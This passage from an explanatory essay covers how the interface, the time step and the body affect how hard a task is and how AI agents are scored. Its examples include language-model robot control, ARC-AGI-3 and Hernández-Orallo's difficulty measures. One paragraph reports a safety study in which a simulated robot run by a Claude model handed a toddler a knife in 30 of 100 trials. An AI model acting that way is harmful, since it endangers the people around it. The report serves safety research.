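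Tallec and colleagues compared this method, Deep Advantage Updating, with standard deep Q-learning on simulated control problems, averaging five runs of each. The time steps ranged from 0.05 down to 0.002 seconds for a four-legged walker called Ant, and from 0.01 down to 0.0005 seconds for a pendulum that the program had to swing upright. Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably well at every step length on Ant, the pendulum and a two-legged walker. Deep Q-learning got worse with shorter steps on Ant, and its results on the pendulum became more erratic as training went on. The results on a fourth problem, balancing a pole on a cart, were too noisy to interpret.

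The new method was not clearly robust to changes in step length on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. Tallec and colleagues suggest that this is because the runner can settle into several poor gaits, including walking on its head. The value can then jump between similar states, which breaks the assumption that V is smooth. The method also needs δt, the step length, as an input, so the designer still supplies a fact about the interface. The researchers left out a group of algorithms that may cope better with short steps, including the proximal policy optimisation that Kanervisto and colleagues used.

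Part of the difficulty of short steps therefore came from the learning method. Shortening the steps left the goal and the physics unchanged and could not lower the best possible score, yet standard Q-learning performed worse. A program that represented its choices differently recovered much of the lost performance.

### Tools for language models

Designers of language-model agents choose actions too, although a language model can write almost any command. *SWE-agent* (2024) studied the commands that programs for repairing software use to move through a collection of code, edit files and run tests. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) reports that *SWE-agent* demonstrated that carefully designed commands significantly improve an agent's ability to do all three, and proposes redesigning software itself for use by machines. *CUA-SWE* (2026) combines coding commands with ordinary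 computer use in a single test, so an agent can write a program and operate it on the screen.

Robots allow a sharper comparison, because the same body can accept commands ranging from motor forces to plain English. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models from several companies four ways to control simulated robots. A model could choose low-level actions such as torques at each step, write a control program in Python, train a new policy by reinforcement learning, or give high-level commands to a pretrained policy. The researchers paused the simulation while the models generated their responses. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models could make at most about 0.4.

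The scores depended as much on the robot and the form of control as on the model. Some models that wrote good balancing programs for a four-legged robot did badly when they had to set its motors directly. The ranking of the models also changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy for a new pinball-like game, in which flippers had to keep a ball in the air, but it did relatively poorly with the other forms of control.

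In another test, a robot arm had to do kitchen jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. The models received camera images and force readings, and they specified movements of the hand, so they didn't have to work out torques for each joint. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. The researchers then gave the models a cursor that they could move over the image from the gripper's camera whenever they needed to check what object was at a particular point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of objects, which contain similar information, made little difference.

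Berman and colleagues also let the models supervise MolmoAct, a pretrained policy that turns images and instructions into arm movements. A model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. All the models did much better than they had without MolmoAct, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it too often overruled movements that would have worked. But it succeeded in a significant share of attempts at three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete. The researchers could tell what the language models contributed only because they had also tested MolmoAct alone.

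The low scores in these experiments were soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, within weeks, the model had used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By November, language models held the top two places on an index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that capabilities on this index had increased more than ninefold in three months, after increasing 2.4-fold in the previous year.

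The interface still matters, even with better models. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, succeeded in 77.8% of attempts on a robot manipulation test when it had tools for measuring distances and suggesting grips. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 61.1% with camera images alone. Comparing the two models without mentioning their tools would be misleading about which one is better at controlling robots.

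A more convenient list of actions doesn't always help, either. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot by the AI data company Toloka. The model succeeded 90% of the time when it turned camera images into movements itself, compared with 30% for a classical control system on the same test. When it chose from a menu of ready-made motions using text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even though the test was easier. The menu version changed both the model's inputs and its available actions, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more. A ready-made action helps only if it fits the situation and the agent has enough information to choose it.

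### Driving a humanoid robot

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. Each model practised a task five times in different scenes. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice.

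| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Average score, including partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra succeeded every time at the piano, at adding numbers on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 combined attempts, and no model finished loading the laundry.

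The practice rule makes this test relevant to the complaint that agents receive their actions ready-made. A model that writes a working grasping routine during practice has created a multi-step action for itself, which it can use again in a new room. The test rewards this work but doesn't measure it separately from success at the tasks.

How much credit a model deserves for walking depends on the software between its code and the robot's joints. If that software includes a trained gait, a command to walk forward is like *grasp* in the cup example, and the model mainly has to decide where to go. Walking is a much greater achievement if the model's code has to coordinate the legs itself. Artificial Analysis says the models directly control the robot, but they do so as coding agents. Berman and colleagues use "direct control" to mean choosing a low-level action at each step, and they treat writing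 a control program as a separate method. The two groups' results therefore aren't comparable just because both used that label and a G1. In the earlier tests, no model could get the humanoid up from the floor by any low-level method.

An agent may also have to get an interface working before it can send any commands. In August 2025, Anthropic staff tried to have Claude Opus 4.1 operate a robot dog without help, and it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, also without help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the people had completed. A test that begins with the robot already connected would have left out the step where Opus 4.1 got stuck.

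Changing the interface can affect how an agent behaves as well as how often it succeeds. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) presented five Claude models with six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. They attribute much of the difference between the two versions to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings. A written description already identifies the toddler and the knife, and Brooks accused researchers of doing this kind of abstraction for their programs.

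### Games that explain neither the controls nor the goal

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests agents on turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, presses buttons, and has to work out what the buttons do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanisms into harder puzzles. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Those scores predate GPT-6 and the other models of autumn 2026, so they don't show what current systems can do.

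The score depends on how many actions an agent uses, and *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. Level l has weight l, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. If first-time players need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent gets the level's weight multiplied by (h/a)², with the multiplier capped at 1.15. The total is divided by the sum of all the levels' weights, and the result cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

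Suppose a game has three levels, weighted 1, 2 and 3. An agent takes 20 actions on the first level, where people need 10, matches people on the second, and never finishes the third. The first level contributes 1 × (10/20)² = 0.25 and the second contributes 2. The score is 2.25/6, or 37.5%, although the agent completed half of the game by weight. Pressing buttons to find out what they do adds actions and so lowers the score. People had to explore too, so the score compares the agent's efficiency with that of a person learning the game for the first time.

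An earlier preview of the test gave efficiency much less weight, ranking agents by the levels they completed and using the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Under those rules, an agent could make up for a poor understanding of the controls through extended trial and error.

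Some of the difficulty comes from how the games look. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games so that the player received short strings of text instead of a grid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules. The copies were approximate, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relationships that text can't reproduce, but the result suggests that a model can be good at discovering hidden rules and still fail when it has to discover them through pictures.

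ARC-AGI-3 still gives the agent its buttons. *VISTA* (2026), which connects language models to these games through images, includes instructions about the available actions in its prompts. Before each move, the model has to predict what it will see, and afterwards it has to describe what changed. An agent can learn this way that a certain button moves a block, and it can combine several presses into a plan, but it doesn't have to discover that it can act by pressing buttons. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests the discovery of effects and goals much better than the invention of actions.

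### What the definition can absorb

These experiments show that the difficulty of a goal depends on the interface. Putting a plate on a stove was much harder for Mythos Preview without a cursor than with one. Any measure of difficulty therefore has to specify the actions and observations, and the results on time steps suggest it may also have to specify the learning method.

These results are consistent with the Legg–Hutter definition, which does not assign a difficulty to a goal on its own. Under the formula, the same task with a different interface is a different environment. An agent may earn 0.06 without a cursor and 0.32 with one, and both values go into the sum. The definition also handles the time-step experiments sensibly. A learner that copes with many step lengths will earn more across those environments than one that copes with only a few, so it will rank higher on that part of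 the sum.

Changes in how agents rank are a bigger problem for anyone using the definition. If one agent is better at writing control programs and another at training policies, their ranking depends on how much weight each form of control gets, as it did for the two agents in the toy example. Experiments that measure the agents' rewards can't determine those weights.

A benchmark with one interface, or even four, is therefore weak evidence about an agent's general intelligence. This is a reason not to draw broad conclusions from a few terms of the sum. To refute the definition itself, a critic would have to show that its weights rank agents wrongly, or that earning reward across all these environments is the wrong thing to measure.

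## Ways to measure how hard a task is

The Legg–Hutter weights depend on how simple an environment is to describe, not on how hard it is to succeed in. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives examples of a simple environment that is hard and a complex one that is easy.

The rules of chess fit on a page, but a player who knows them and sees every move still has trouble working out what to do. An environment can also be complex but easy. For example, it could show the agent a fixed list of a million random bits, one at a time, and give reward whenever the agent's action repeats the bit it has just seen. The agent only has to copy what it sees, but any program for this environment has to contain the list, so the environment's complexity is about a million bits and its weight is around 2^(−1,000,000).

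Hernández-Orallo also proves that a simple environment can't require a long policy. If a deterministic environment μ runs for t steps, its simplest optimal policy has a complexity of at most K(μ) + K(t) + c, where the constant c doesn't depend on μ or t. This is because a policy can contain a description of the environment, simulate every possible course of action and pick the best one. A short program could play perfect chess this way, but no computer could finish running it. A measure of difficulty therefore has to count computing time as well as the length of the policy, or it would rate chess as easy.

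### The least effort that is good enough

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, builds such a measure in three steps.

1. Set a pass mark. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a policy is acceptable if its expected score is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, a robot that gets 1 for each cup it delivers may drop one cup in ten.
2. Work out the effort of each acceptable policy π. This is L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ), where L(π) is the length of its program in bits and S(π, μ) is the number of computing steps it is expected to take in each attempt at task μ.
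3. Take the lowest effort of any acceptable policy. This is the difficulty of the task.

The logarithm comes from a search method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Someone who has no idea how to do a task could try programs at random or in order of length. There are about 2^L programs of length L, so running each one for S steps takes about 2^L × S steps in total. The binary logarithm of that total is L + log₂ S. Each extra unit of difficulty therefore doubles the number of steps in a blind search.

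A test that psychologists have given to dolphins and sea lions shows how the pass mark affects a task's difficulty. The animal sees two panels of dots and has to choose the one with fewer. Hernández-Orallo wrote programs that do this without counting the dots. They pick random points on each panel, check how many are black, and choose the lighter panel. This method makes mistakes because the dots vary in size. It scores 57.5% with one point per panel, 74.6% with ten, 84.95% with 50 and 86.75% with 100. Many animal studies treat 80% as success, so 50 points are enough by that standard. None of the four programs would reach a pass mark of 90%, so the task would then require a more complex policy.

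The same calculation can show how much the household robot's task depends on its interface. Suppose the cheapest acceptable policy for delivering the cup has the following costs. (The numbers are invented, and real programs would be much longer.)

| Interface | Program length | Computing steps | Difficulty | Blind search at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands such as *grasp* | 20 bits | 2^10 | 20 + 10 = 30 | About 1 second |
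| Torques for each joint | 60 bits | 2^20 | 60 + 20 = 80 | About 38 million years |

The goal is the same in both rows, but the task with torques is 50 units harder. Most of the difference comes from the translator g, the software that turns commands into torques. Moving g from the environment to the agent leaves the expected reward unchanged, but the agent's policy must then include g or something else that does the same job. Joining a 20-bit policy to a 40-bit translator gives a policy of about 60 bits. The difficulty with torques can't be higher than the effort of this combined policy, but it could be lower if a policy that produced torques directly, without the commands, took less effort. This measure can therefore show how much work a ready-made set of actions has saved, which the reward can't.

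The measure also avoids one of the problems with time steps. A robot that checks its sensors 1,000 times a second seems to compute more than one that checks them ten times a second, even if both are only waiting for someone to ask for a cup. Hernández-Orallo lets programs sleep until a chosen time and counts no computation for the steps they sleep through.

The measured difficulty still depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the task is to reproduce a long text, and the agent sees the correct text after each attempt. With only one attempt, an acceptable policy has to contain the text in some compressed form, but with many, a short policy can copy the text shown after the previous attempt. With unlimited attempts, even a policy that tries every possible program and keeps the best one can become acceptable, because its early failures stop affecting the average. Such a policy would make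 many very different tasks look equally difficult. Hernández-Orallo therefore suggests fixing a finite number of attempts, which someone has to choose along with the tolerance.

### Grouping tasks by difficulty

A measure of difficulty makes it possible to replace the Legg–Hutter weights. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) takes the idea from the C-test, an earlier intelligence test he helped design, in which people continue series of letters. The series *a, d, g, j* has a difficulty of 9 and continues with *m*, while *c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d* has a difficulty of 14 and continues with *d*. These difficulties came from the programs that generate the series. People's success on the test was related to the difficulties and to their results on IQ tests.

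In a letter series, the program that generates the series is both the task and its solution, so one number can describe both. In an interactive task, the environment and the policy are different programs. Legg and Hutter based their weights on the environment, but Hernández-Orallo argues that a proper generalisation of the C-test should use the policy.

His alternative first sorts the tasks into groups of equal difficulty, h. An agent's result for a group is the weighted share of its tasks that the agent does acceptably:

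Ψ_h(π) = Σ p(μ|h) × A(π, μ),

where the sum runs over the tasks of difficulty h, A(π, μ) is 1 if the policy is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, and the weights p(μ|h) add up to 1. The overall score combines the groups:

Ψ(π) = Σ w(h) × Ψ_h(π),

where w(h) is the weight of each group.

Within a group, Hernández-Orallo still gives simpler environments more weight. If a group has two tasks, with complexities of 8 and 10 bits, their original weights of 1/256 and 1/1,024 become 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that can do only the simpler task gets 0.8 for the group.

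The change mainly affects how much each group counts relative to the others. Suppose one environment has a complexity of 2 bits and gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, while another has a complexity of 10 bits and is very hard. Under the Legg–Hutter formula, the easy environment adds 0.25 to every agent's score, while mastering the hard one adds only about 0.001. Grouping by difficulty puts the easy environment in the lowest group, where every agent passes it. If the groups have equal weight, success in the hard group counts as much as success in the lowest one. An agent that can do everything up to difficulty 40 then scores about twice as high as one that can do everything up to difficulty 20.

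Separate results for each difficulty group also show differences that a total hides. Suppose agent A passes all tasks of difficulty 10, half of those of difficulty 20 and none of those of difficulty 30, while agent B passes 70%, 50% and 30% of the same groups. If the groups are weighted equally, both agents get the same total, even though A is more reliable on easy tasks and B can sometimes do hard ones. Someone choosing a household robot might well prefer A for its reliability.

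Giving every difficulty group equal weight, with no upper limit on difficulty, keeps scores finite only if difficulty means program length alone. An 80-bit policy can't be acceptable for a task of difficulty 81 or more, because the task's difficulty would then be 80 or less, so the policy's score comes from a limited number of groups. If difficulty also includes computing time, a short program that searches exhaustively can pass harder and harder tasks by running longer, and its total score can grow without limit. Hernández-Orallo suggests giving harder groups less weight, testing only a certain range of difficulties, or limiting the agent's computing steps. All three bring back some of the arbitrary choice that the grouping was meant to remove, but the tester can see what the choice favours.

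### An experiment with cellular automata

Hernández-Orallo's 2013 study tested whether complicated environments are harder for agents. It used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a rule gives each cell a new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules produce intricate patterns.

The study used four rules on a ring of 21 cells that began with alternating 0s and 1s. An agent occupied one cell and could see the contents of that cell and the one on either side. At each step it could stay or move one cell left or right, and it could keep, swap or set the value of its cell. It earned more reward when there were more 1s near it, and the closest cells counted most. The study ran 2,000 policies for 300 steps each. Of these, 100 moved at random and 1,900 were random programs of up to 20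 instructions, in a small language with six kinds of instruction.

Hernández-Orallo measured an environment's difficulty as the binary logarithm of the number of programs one would have to sample, favouring short programs, to have an even chance of finding a good one. With a tolerance of 25%, a program counted as good if it got at least three quarters of the way from the average reward in the sample to the best. He then repeated the calculation with 9,500 programs.

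| Rule | Complexity of its pattern without an agent | Difficulty with no tolerance | Difficulty with 25% tolerance | Difficulty with 25% tolerance, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | Lowest | 8.81 | 8.34 | 9.39 |
| 184 | Second lowest | 4.88 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| 122 | Second highest | 8.01 | 7.38 | 7.55 |
| 110 | Highest | 8.90 | 3.10 | 8.87 |

The complexity of the patterns was a poor guide to difficulty. Rule 164 has the simplest pattern but was the hardest environment at 25% tolerance in both samples. One reason may be that each policy started with the cells as the previous one had left them. Some policies left very few 1s under rule 164, and later ones had trouble recovering. The average reward was 0.12 when each policy started fresh and 0.06 when it didn't.

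Rule 110 shows how much the estimates can depend on the sample. Finding a good program took about nine tries with the smaller sample and more than 450 with the larger one. The larger sample contained a better program, which raised the best reward from 0.74 to 0.81 and the pass mark from about 0.70 to 0.75. Even the best program in the smaller sample would have missed the new mark. The complexity of the simplest best program also rose, from 7 to 15. The other three estimates at 25% tolerance changed by about one unit or less.

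Four rules and one small programming language are enough to show that a more complex pattern doesn't always make an environment harder, but not to establish how complexity and difficulty are related in general.

### Measuring tasks in physical units

Counting bits and computing steps does little to predict whether a robot's battery will last until it has delivered a cup. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues proposed describing tasks in physical terms, as aircraft engineers do when they calculate how wind or cargo will affect a flight. They wanted to compare even systems that had done different tasks, and to make a task easier or harder in a controlled way.

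Their outline describes a world by its variables, the values these can take, its starting state and the laws by which it changes. A task specifies states to reach and states to avoid. Every task must also account for time and energy, since every physical action uses them. The agent consists of a controller and a body. The body is the interface, which the theory represents by one list of the variables the controller can read and another of those it can set. The theory treats the body as part of the task and its environment, and leaves the workings of the controller to a different theory.

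For example, in a simple driving task, a 2-kilogram vehicle with 10 joules of fuel has to travel 8 metres over a frictionless surface in less than 5 seconds and have some fuel left. The controller can read the vehicle's position and set its power from 0 to 10 watts. Thórisson and colleagues calculate the first and last rows below, and the other two come from the same equations.

| Power | Time taken | Fuel left | Result |
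|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts until the fuel runs out | 2.86 seconds | None | Fails |
| 10 watts for 0.27 seconds, then none | 4.96 seconds | 7.3 joules | Succeeds |
| 1.2 watts throughout | 4.93 seconds | 4.1 joules | Succeeds |
| 0.15 watts throughout | 9.87 seconds | 8.5 joules | Fails |

All four methods would succeed without the limits on time and fuel, so leaving those limits out of the description would make the task look easier than it is.

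Thórisson and colleagues suggest comparing tasks by dividing the number of successful action sequences by the number of possible sequences. This gives the chance that an agent acting at random succeeds. For the robot with four commands, the ratio was 13/1,024. Doing two such tasks in a row multiplies the ratios, so random commands would deliver two cups about once in 6,200 attempts. But the ratio doesn't reflect feedback, so it is the same for the 3,500-dial lock whether or not the dials click.

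Thórisson and colleagues said that no complete theory of this kind existed and that researchers would have to build it piece by piece. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) describes software that some of them worked on for constructing and scaling tasks. Later, *About the Intricacy of Tasks* (Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues, 2022) proposed separating two things that people usually call difficulty. Intricacy depends only on the physical properties of a task and its environment, and it has several dimensions instead of a single number. Difficulty depends on how that intricacy relates to what a particular learner knows.

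On this view, a kitchen can be equally intricate for two identical robots but more difficult for the one that has never handled a cup. The distinction is useful because training can make a task less difficult without changing the task itself. However, the measure assumes that the task's designer knows all its variables, and someone still has to decide how detailed the description should be, such as whether to describe a cup as one object with a position or as a handle, a rim and a quantity of hot tea. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled how the level of detail in an agent's own representation of a task affects the task's intricacy.

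### Are bodily tasks harder in themselves?

In 1988, the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers already did well at mathematics, chess and IQ tests but couldn't perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. The psychologist Steven Pinker later summed this up as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", as *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* recounts. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

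A task can be called easy because using a policy for it takes little effort or because finding one does, a distinction that Hernández-Orallo also makes. An adult who picks up a cup is using a policy that evolution and years of childhood practice have already produced, while an engineer who builds a robot to do it has to produce one. Chess is too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it, so human players have to find much more of their policy for themselves. The difficulty of building the robot therefore does not necessarily show that bodily tasks are harder in themselves, or that people are wrong to think them easy.

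People also tend to judge difficulty by comparing themselves with one another. Someone who walks a marathon at an ordinary pace finishes in about nine hours, about four and a half times as long as the fastest runners take. A chess beginner with four and a half times as long to think as a grandmaster would still hardly ever win. Walking may therefore seem easy because nearly everyone is good at it, even if the ability took a great deal of evolution to develop.

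Richard Ngo draws a different lesson from the paradox in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. Chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft needed less general intelligence than people had expected, and training on such games produced narrow agents. Ngo concludes that training environments may matter more than researchers think. His point is about what a task requires an agent to learn, which is different from how hard the task is. A task could have a very high difficulty score and still require only one specialised skill.

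Simulated runners give good reason to doubt that controlling a body always requires a complicated policy. In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht trained linear policies on simulated running and walking tasks, with results competitive with those of neural networks at the time. A linear policy sets each motor by multiplying every sensor reading by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The standard version of Half-Cheetah, the two-legged runner from the time-step experiments, has 17 readings and six motors, so its linear policy has only about a hundred weights. At 32 bits each, they take up less than 4,000 bits, and the policy takes very few computing steps to run.

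Part of the explanation is the interface. The runner receives exact joint angles and speeds, and it only has to run forward on flat ground. A household robot has to find a cup in a camera image, in a kitchen it may never have seen. The runner's mechanics may also make running easier. The example shows that having a body isn't enough to make a task hard, but it doesn't show that household tasks are easy. Variety and perception may account for much of their difficulty. The rapid progress of language models at controlling robots in 2026 fits this view, since those models already had broad knowledge and could interpret images.

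### Computing the measures and choosing the interface

Calculating the difficulty of a realistic task is usually impractical. The length of the shortest acceptable program is uncomputable in general, because some programs run forever and no method can always identify them. Adding the logarithm of the number of computing steps to the length helps, since a search can abandon any program once its total exceeds the best found so far. But the search may still take far too long, and random tasks need repeated trials to check whether a policy passes. Hernández-Orallo's 2015 paper adds another term for the effort of this checking.

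Proving an upper limit on a task's difficulty is much easier than proving a lower limit. In the cup example, a 60-bit program that takes 2^20 steps proves that the difficulty with torques is at most 80. Proving that it isn't lower means ruling out every program that would give a lower score, which could take around 2^80 steps. Most difficulty scores for real tasks would therefore be upper limits, and they would fall whenever someone found a better program.

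When Legg and Joel Veness built a practical test from randomly sampled programs, they noted that calculating the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test had required running more than 2 trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo accepts that calculating difficulties may be hard but replies that test designers need to do it only once, before the test. Without this step, agents may spend their time on thousands of tasks that reveal nothing about them. This is a good argument for small, carefully designed tests, but it doesn't make the calculation possible for the tasks a robot faces in a kitchen. Thórisson and colleagues face the same limit, because they can list all the action sequences only for very small tasks.

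All these measures also assume a given interface. Writing Hernández-Orallo's policies as programs requires a set of actions, and a body in task theory is a list of variables that someone has already drawn up. The measures can show how much work a command such as *grasp* saves, but not how hard it was to think of that command.

A tester can make learning what a robot's commands do part of the task by randomly swapping their effects before each trial. No fixed sequence of commands will then pass reliably, so an acceptable policy must include some way of finding out what they do, and the difficulty score includes the work this takes. But the tester still supplies the commands, and a policy that invents its own multi-step actions lowers the score only if it is shorter or faster than every acceptable policy that doesn't.

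## Separating intelligence from what the body contributes

A person who loses both legs can achieve fewer goals, but few people would say the injury has made them less intelligent. Legg and Hutter's description of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals seems to imply that it has. The same problem arises with power. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

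### Competence and its components

One answer is that the phrase describes competence, the ability of an agent to achieve goals using all its resources. On this view, competence depends on intelligence, but also on factors such as the agent's sensors, its actuators (the parts that act on the world, such as legs and grippers), the speed and memory of its hardware, and the models of the world it has already learned. Someone who loses their legs becomes less competent because they have lost actuators, but their intelligence doesn't change.

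This account divides cognition, the process that leads from observations to actions, into three levels:

1. A direct link from an observation to an action, as in a look-up table. A robot that always closes its gripper when it feels pressure on its palm works at this level.
2. A procedure that works out an action from observations, memories and current preferences, often by simulating part of the world. It would let a robot plan a route around a chair that someone has just moved.
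3. A process that improves the procedures at level 2, or improves itself. If one of the robot's wheels wears down and the robot starts drifting to the left, this process corrects its model of how it moves.

The account uses *understanding* for level 2 and *intelligence* only for level 3. In familiar situations, competence comes mostly from level 2. If an agent's models are already right and nothing unexpected happens, level 3 adds nothing to its results, so a test can reveal level 3 only by putting the agent in new circumstances. Even a new problem may not reveal it. Suppose a hunter-gatherer can't climb a thorny tree, so they knock down its fruit with a branch from another tree. Someone who already knows that a long stick can dislodge loose objects could work this out at level 2, without changing any of their models.

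A company can do things that no individual could, but this is poor evidence that it is more intelligent unless we account for the difference in interface. A company acts through thousands of hands, many bank accounts and a legal department. Some people call companies superintelligent because of what they can do, and use them as a guide to how superintelligent AI might behave, without making this adjustment.

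Most people use the word "intelligence" more broadly than this account. A chess program that has stopped learning has no level 3, yet many would call its play intelligent. The levels also overlap, because level 3 also turns observations into actions, but acts on the agent's own models. The separation is still useful, whatever we call the parts. A faster processor or a better learning process might help the household robot deliver a cup sooner, but only the better learning process is likely to help much when a wheel breaks in a way the robot has never experienced.

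### Whether wealth and strength belong to the agent

A billion dollars would help someone achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making them more intelligent. Defenders of Legg–Hutter intelligence reply that the formula already excludes wealth, because it scores every policy over the same set of environments. Wealth is part of the state of the world, not part of the policy. An agent's score includes environments where it starts rich and ones where it starts poor, regardless of how much money its owner has.

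The same reply applies to physical strength and lost legs. The sum includes environments in which the agent's signals move a pair of legs and others in which they don't. A person who loses their legs moves from the first kind of environment to the second, but their policy stays the same. This is also why Ngo warned readers not to think that the definition favours stronger agents.

Charisma is harder to assign to either the agent or the body, because a policy can include or learn social skills, but a pleasant voice belongs to the body. Critics add that in people all these abilities are physical, including reasoning, so it isn't obvious why strength should count as part of the world and reasoning as part of the agent. Usefulness in many environments doesn't determine what counts as intelligence either. People often count factual knowledge as part of intelligence but not money, even though a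 billion dollars would have helped almost anyone alive between 1900 and 2020, while knowing when US presidents were born helps in far fewer situations.

The defenders are right about the formula, but the critics' objection does apply to the phrase, because people often quote it without the assumptions behind it. The formula also treats more things as part of the agent than the three-level account would. If an environment requires an action at every tick, a robot with a slower processor can consider fewer plans before it has to respond, so it follows a different policy and may get a lower score. The formula excludes the robot's legs and its owner's bank account but includes the effects of the robot's processor, memory and existing knowledge.

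### Walking with little or no control

It is easy to define the legs as part of the environment, but in a physical machine it can be hard to tell how much of the walking comes from the legs and how much from the controller.

A passive walker is a set of rigid, hinged parts that can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or a controller. Gravity provides the energy, and the lengths and weights of the parts make the legs swing at the right time. *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004) traces toys of this kind back to at least 1888. In the late 1980s, the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer proposed starting with these machines and adding power later, as the Wright brothers had done with gliders.

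In *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers*, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) describe three such robots, which can walk on level ground. They measure efficiency by the cost of transport, which is the energy a walker uses divided by the product of its weight and the distance it travels. The Cornell University robot weighs about 125 newtons (12.7 kilograms) and uses 11 watts when walking at 0.44 metres per second, so its cost of transport is 11/(125 × 0.44) = 0.2. A separate measure, the mechanical cost of transport, counts only the work that the motors or muscles do.

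| Walker | Total cost of transport | Mechanical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Person | About 0.2 | About 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | Not reported |
| Honda's Asimo | About 3.2 | About 1.6 |

The figures for Asimo, a humanoid that always controls all its joint angles, are estimates from its weight, speed and battery. The Cornell robot uses about as much energy for its weight as a person does, and its control program has only 68 lines of code. The program mainly responds to switches in the feet by releasing a spring that pushes off from one ankle. The robot's speed, path and joint movements result from its mechanical design and that push.

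The other robots' total energy use per unit of weight and distance is a poor measure of how well they walk. Most of the Delft robot's energy use comes from reducing the pressure of the carbon dioxide that powers its artificial muscles. The MIT robot is light and slow but carries a powerful computer.

Simple control also limits what a robot can do. The Cornell robot can only walk forward, whereas Asimo could turn, climb stairs and avoid obstacles. Even after its builders had tuned the Cornell robot as well as they could, only about 30% of launches succeeded. They tried several foot shapes and levels of stiffness, and only one combination worked. Bhounsule (2017), in *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, concludes that passive-dynamic robots are efficient but have shown limited stability, robustness and versatility.

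The MIT robot shows that a body can also make learning easier. It learned to walk on level ground in 10 to 20 minutes using reinforcement learning. Before training, its controller output zero whatever the sensors detected, yet the robot could already walk down a ramp. Its builders had also left out the knees to reduce the number of joints and possible control strategies. Judging the learning algorithm by its speed alone would credit it with work the builders had done. This is also a problem for the three-level account, because how well level 3 appears to work can depend on the body.

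### Measuring what the world does by itself

Researchers call the contribution of the body and surroundings to an agent's behaviour morphological computation. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, proposed two ways to measure it. They write W for the present state of the world, including the body, A for the signal that the controller sends to the actuators, and W′ for the next state of the world. The first measure, which I'll call the world measure here, is

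I(W′; W | A) = H(W′ | A) − H(W′ | W, A).

H is uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The formula measures how much knowing the world's present state reduces uncertainty about its next state when the action is already known. Zahedi and Ay divide the result by its largest possible value, but with two states that value is 1 bit, so the division doesn't change the result.

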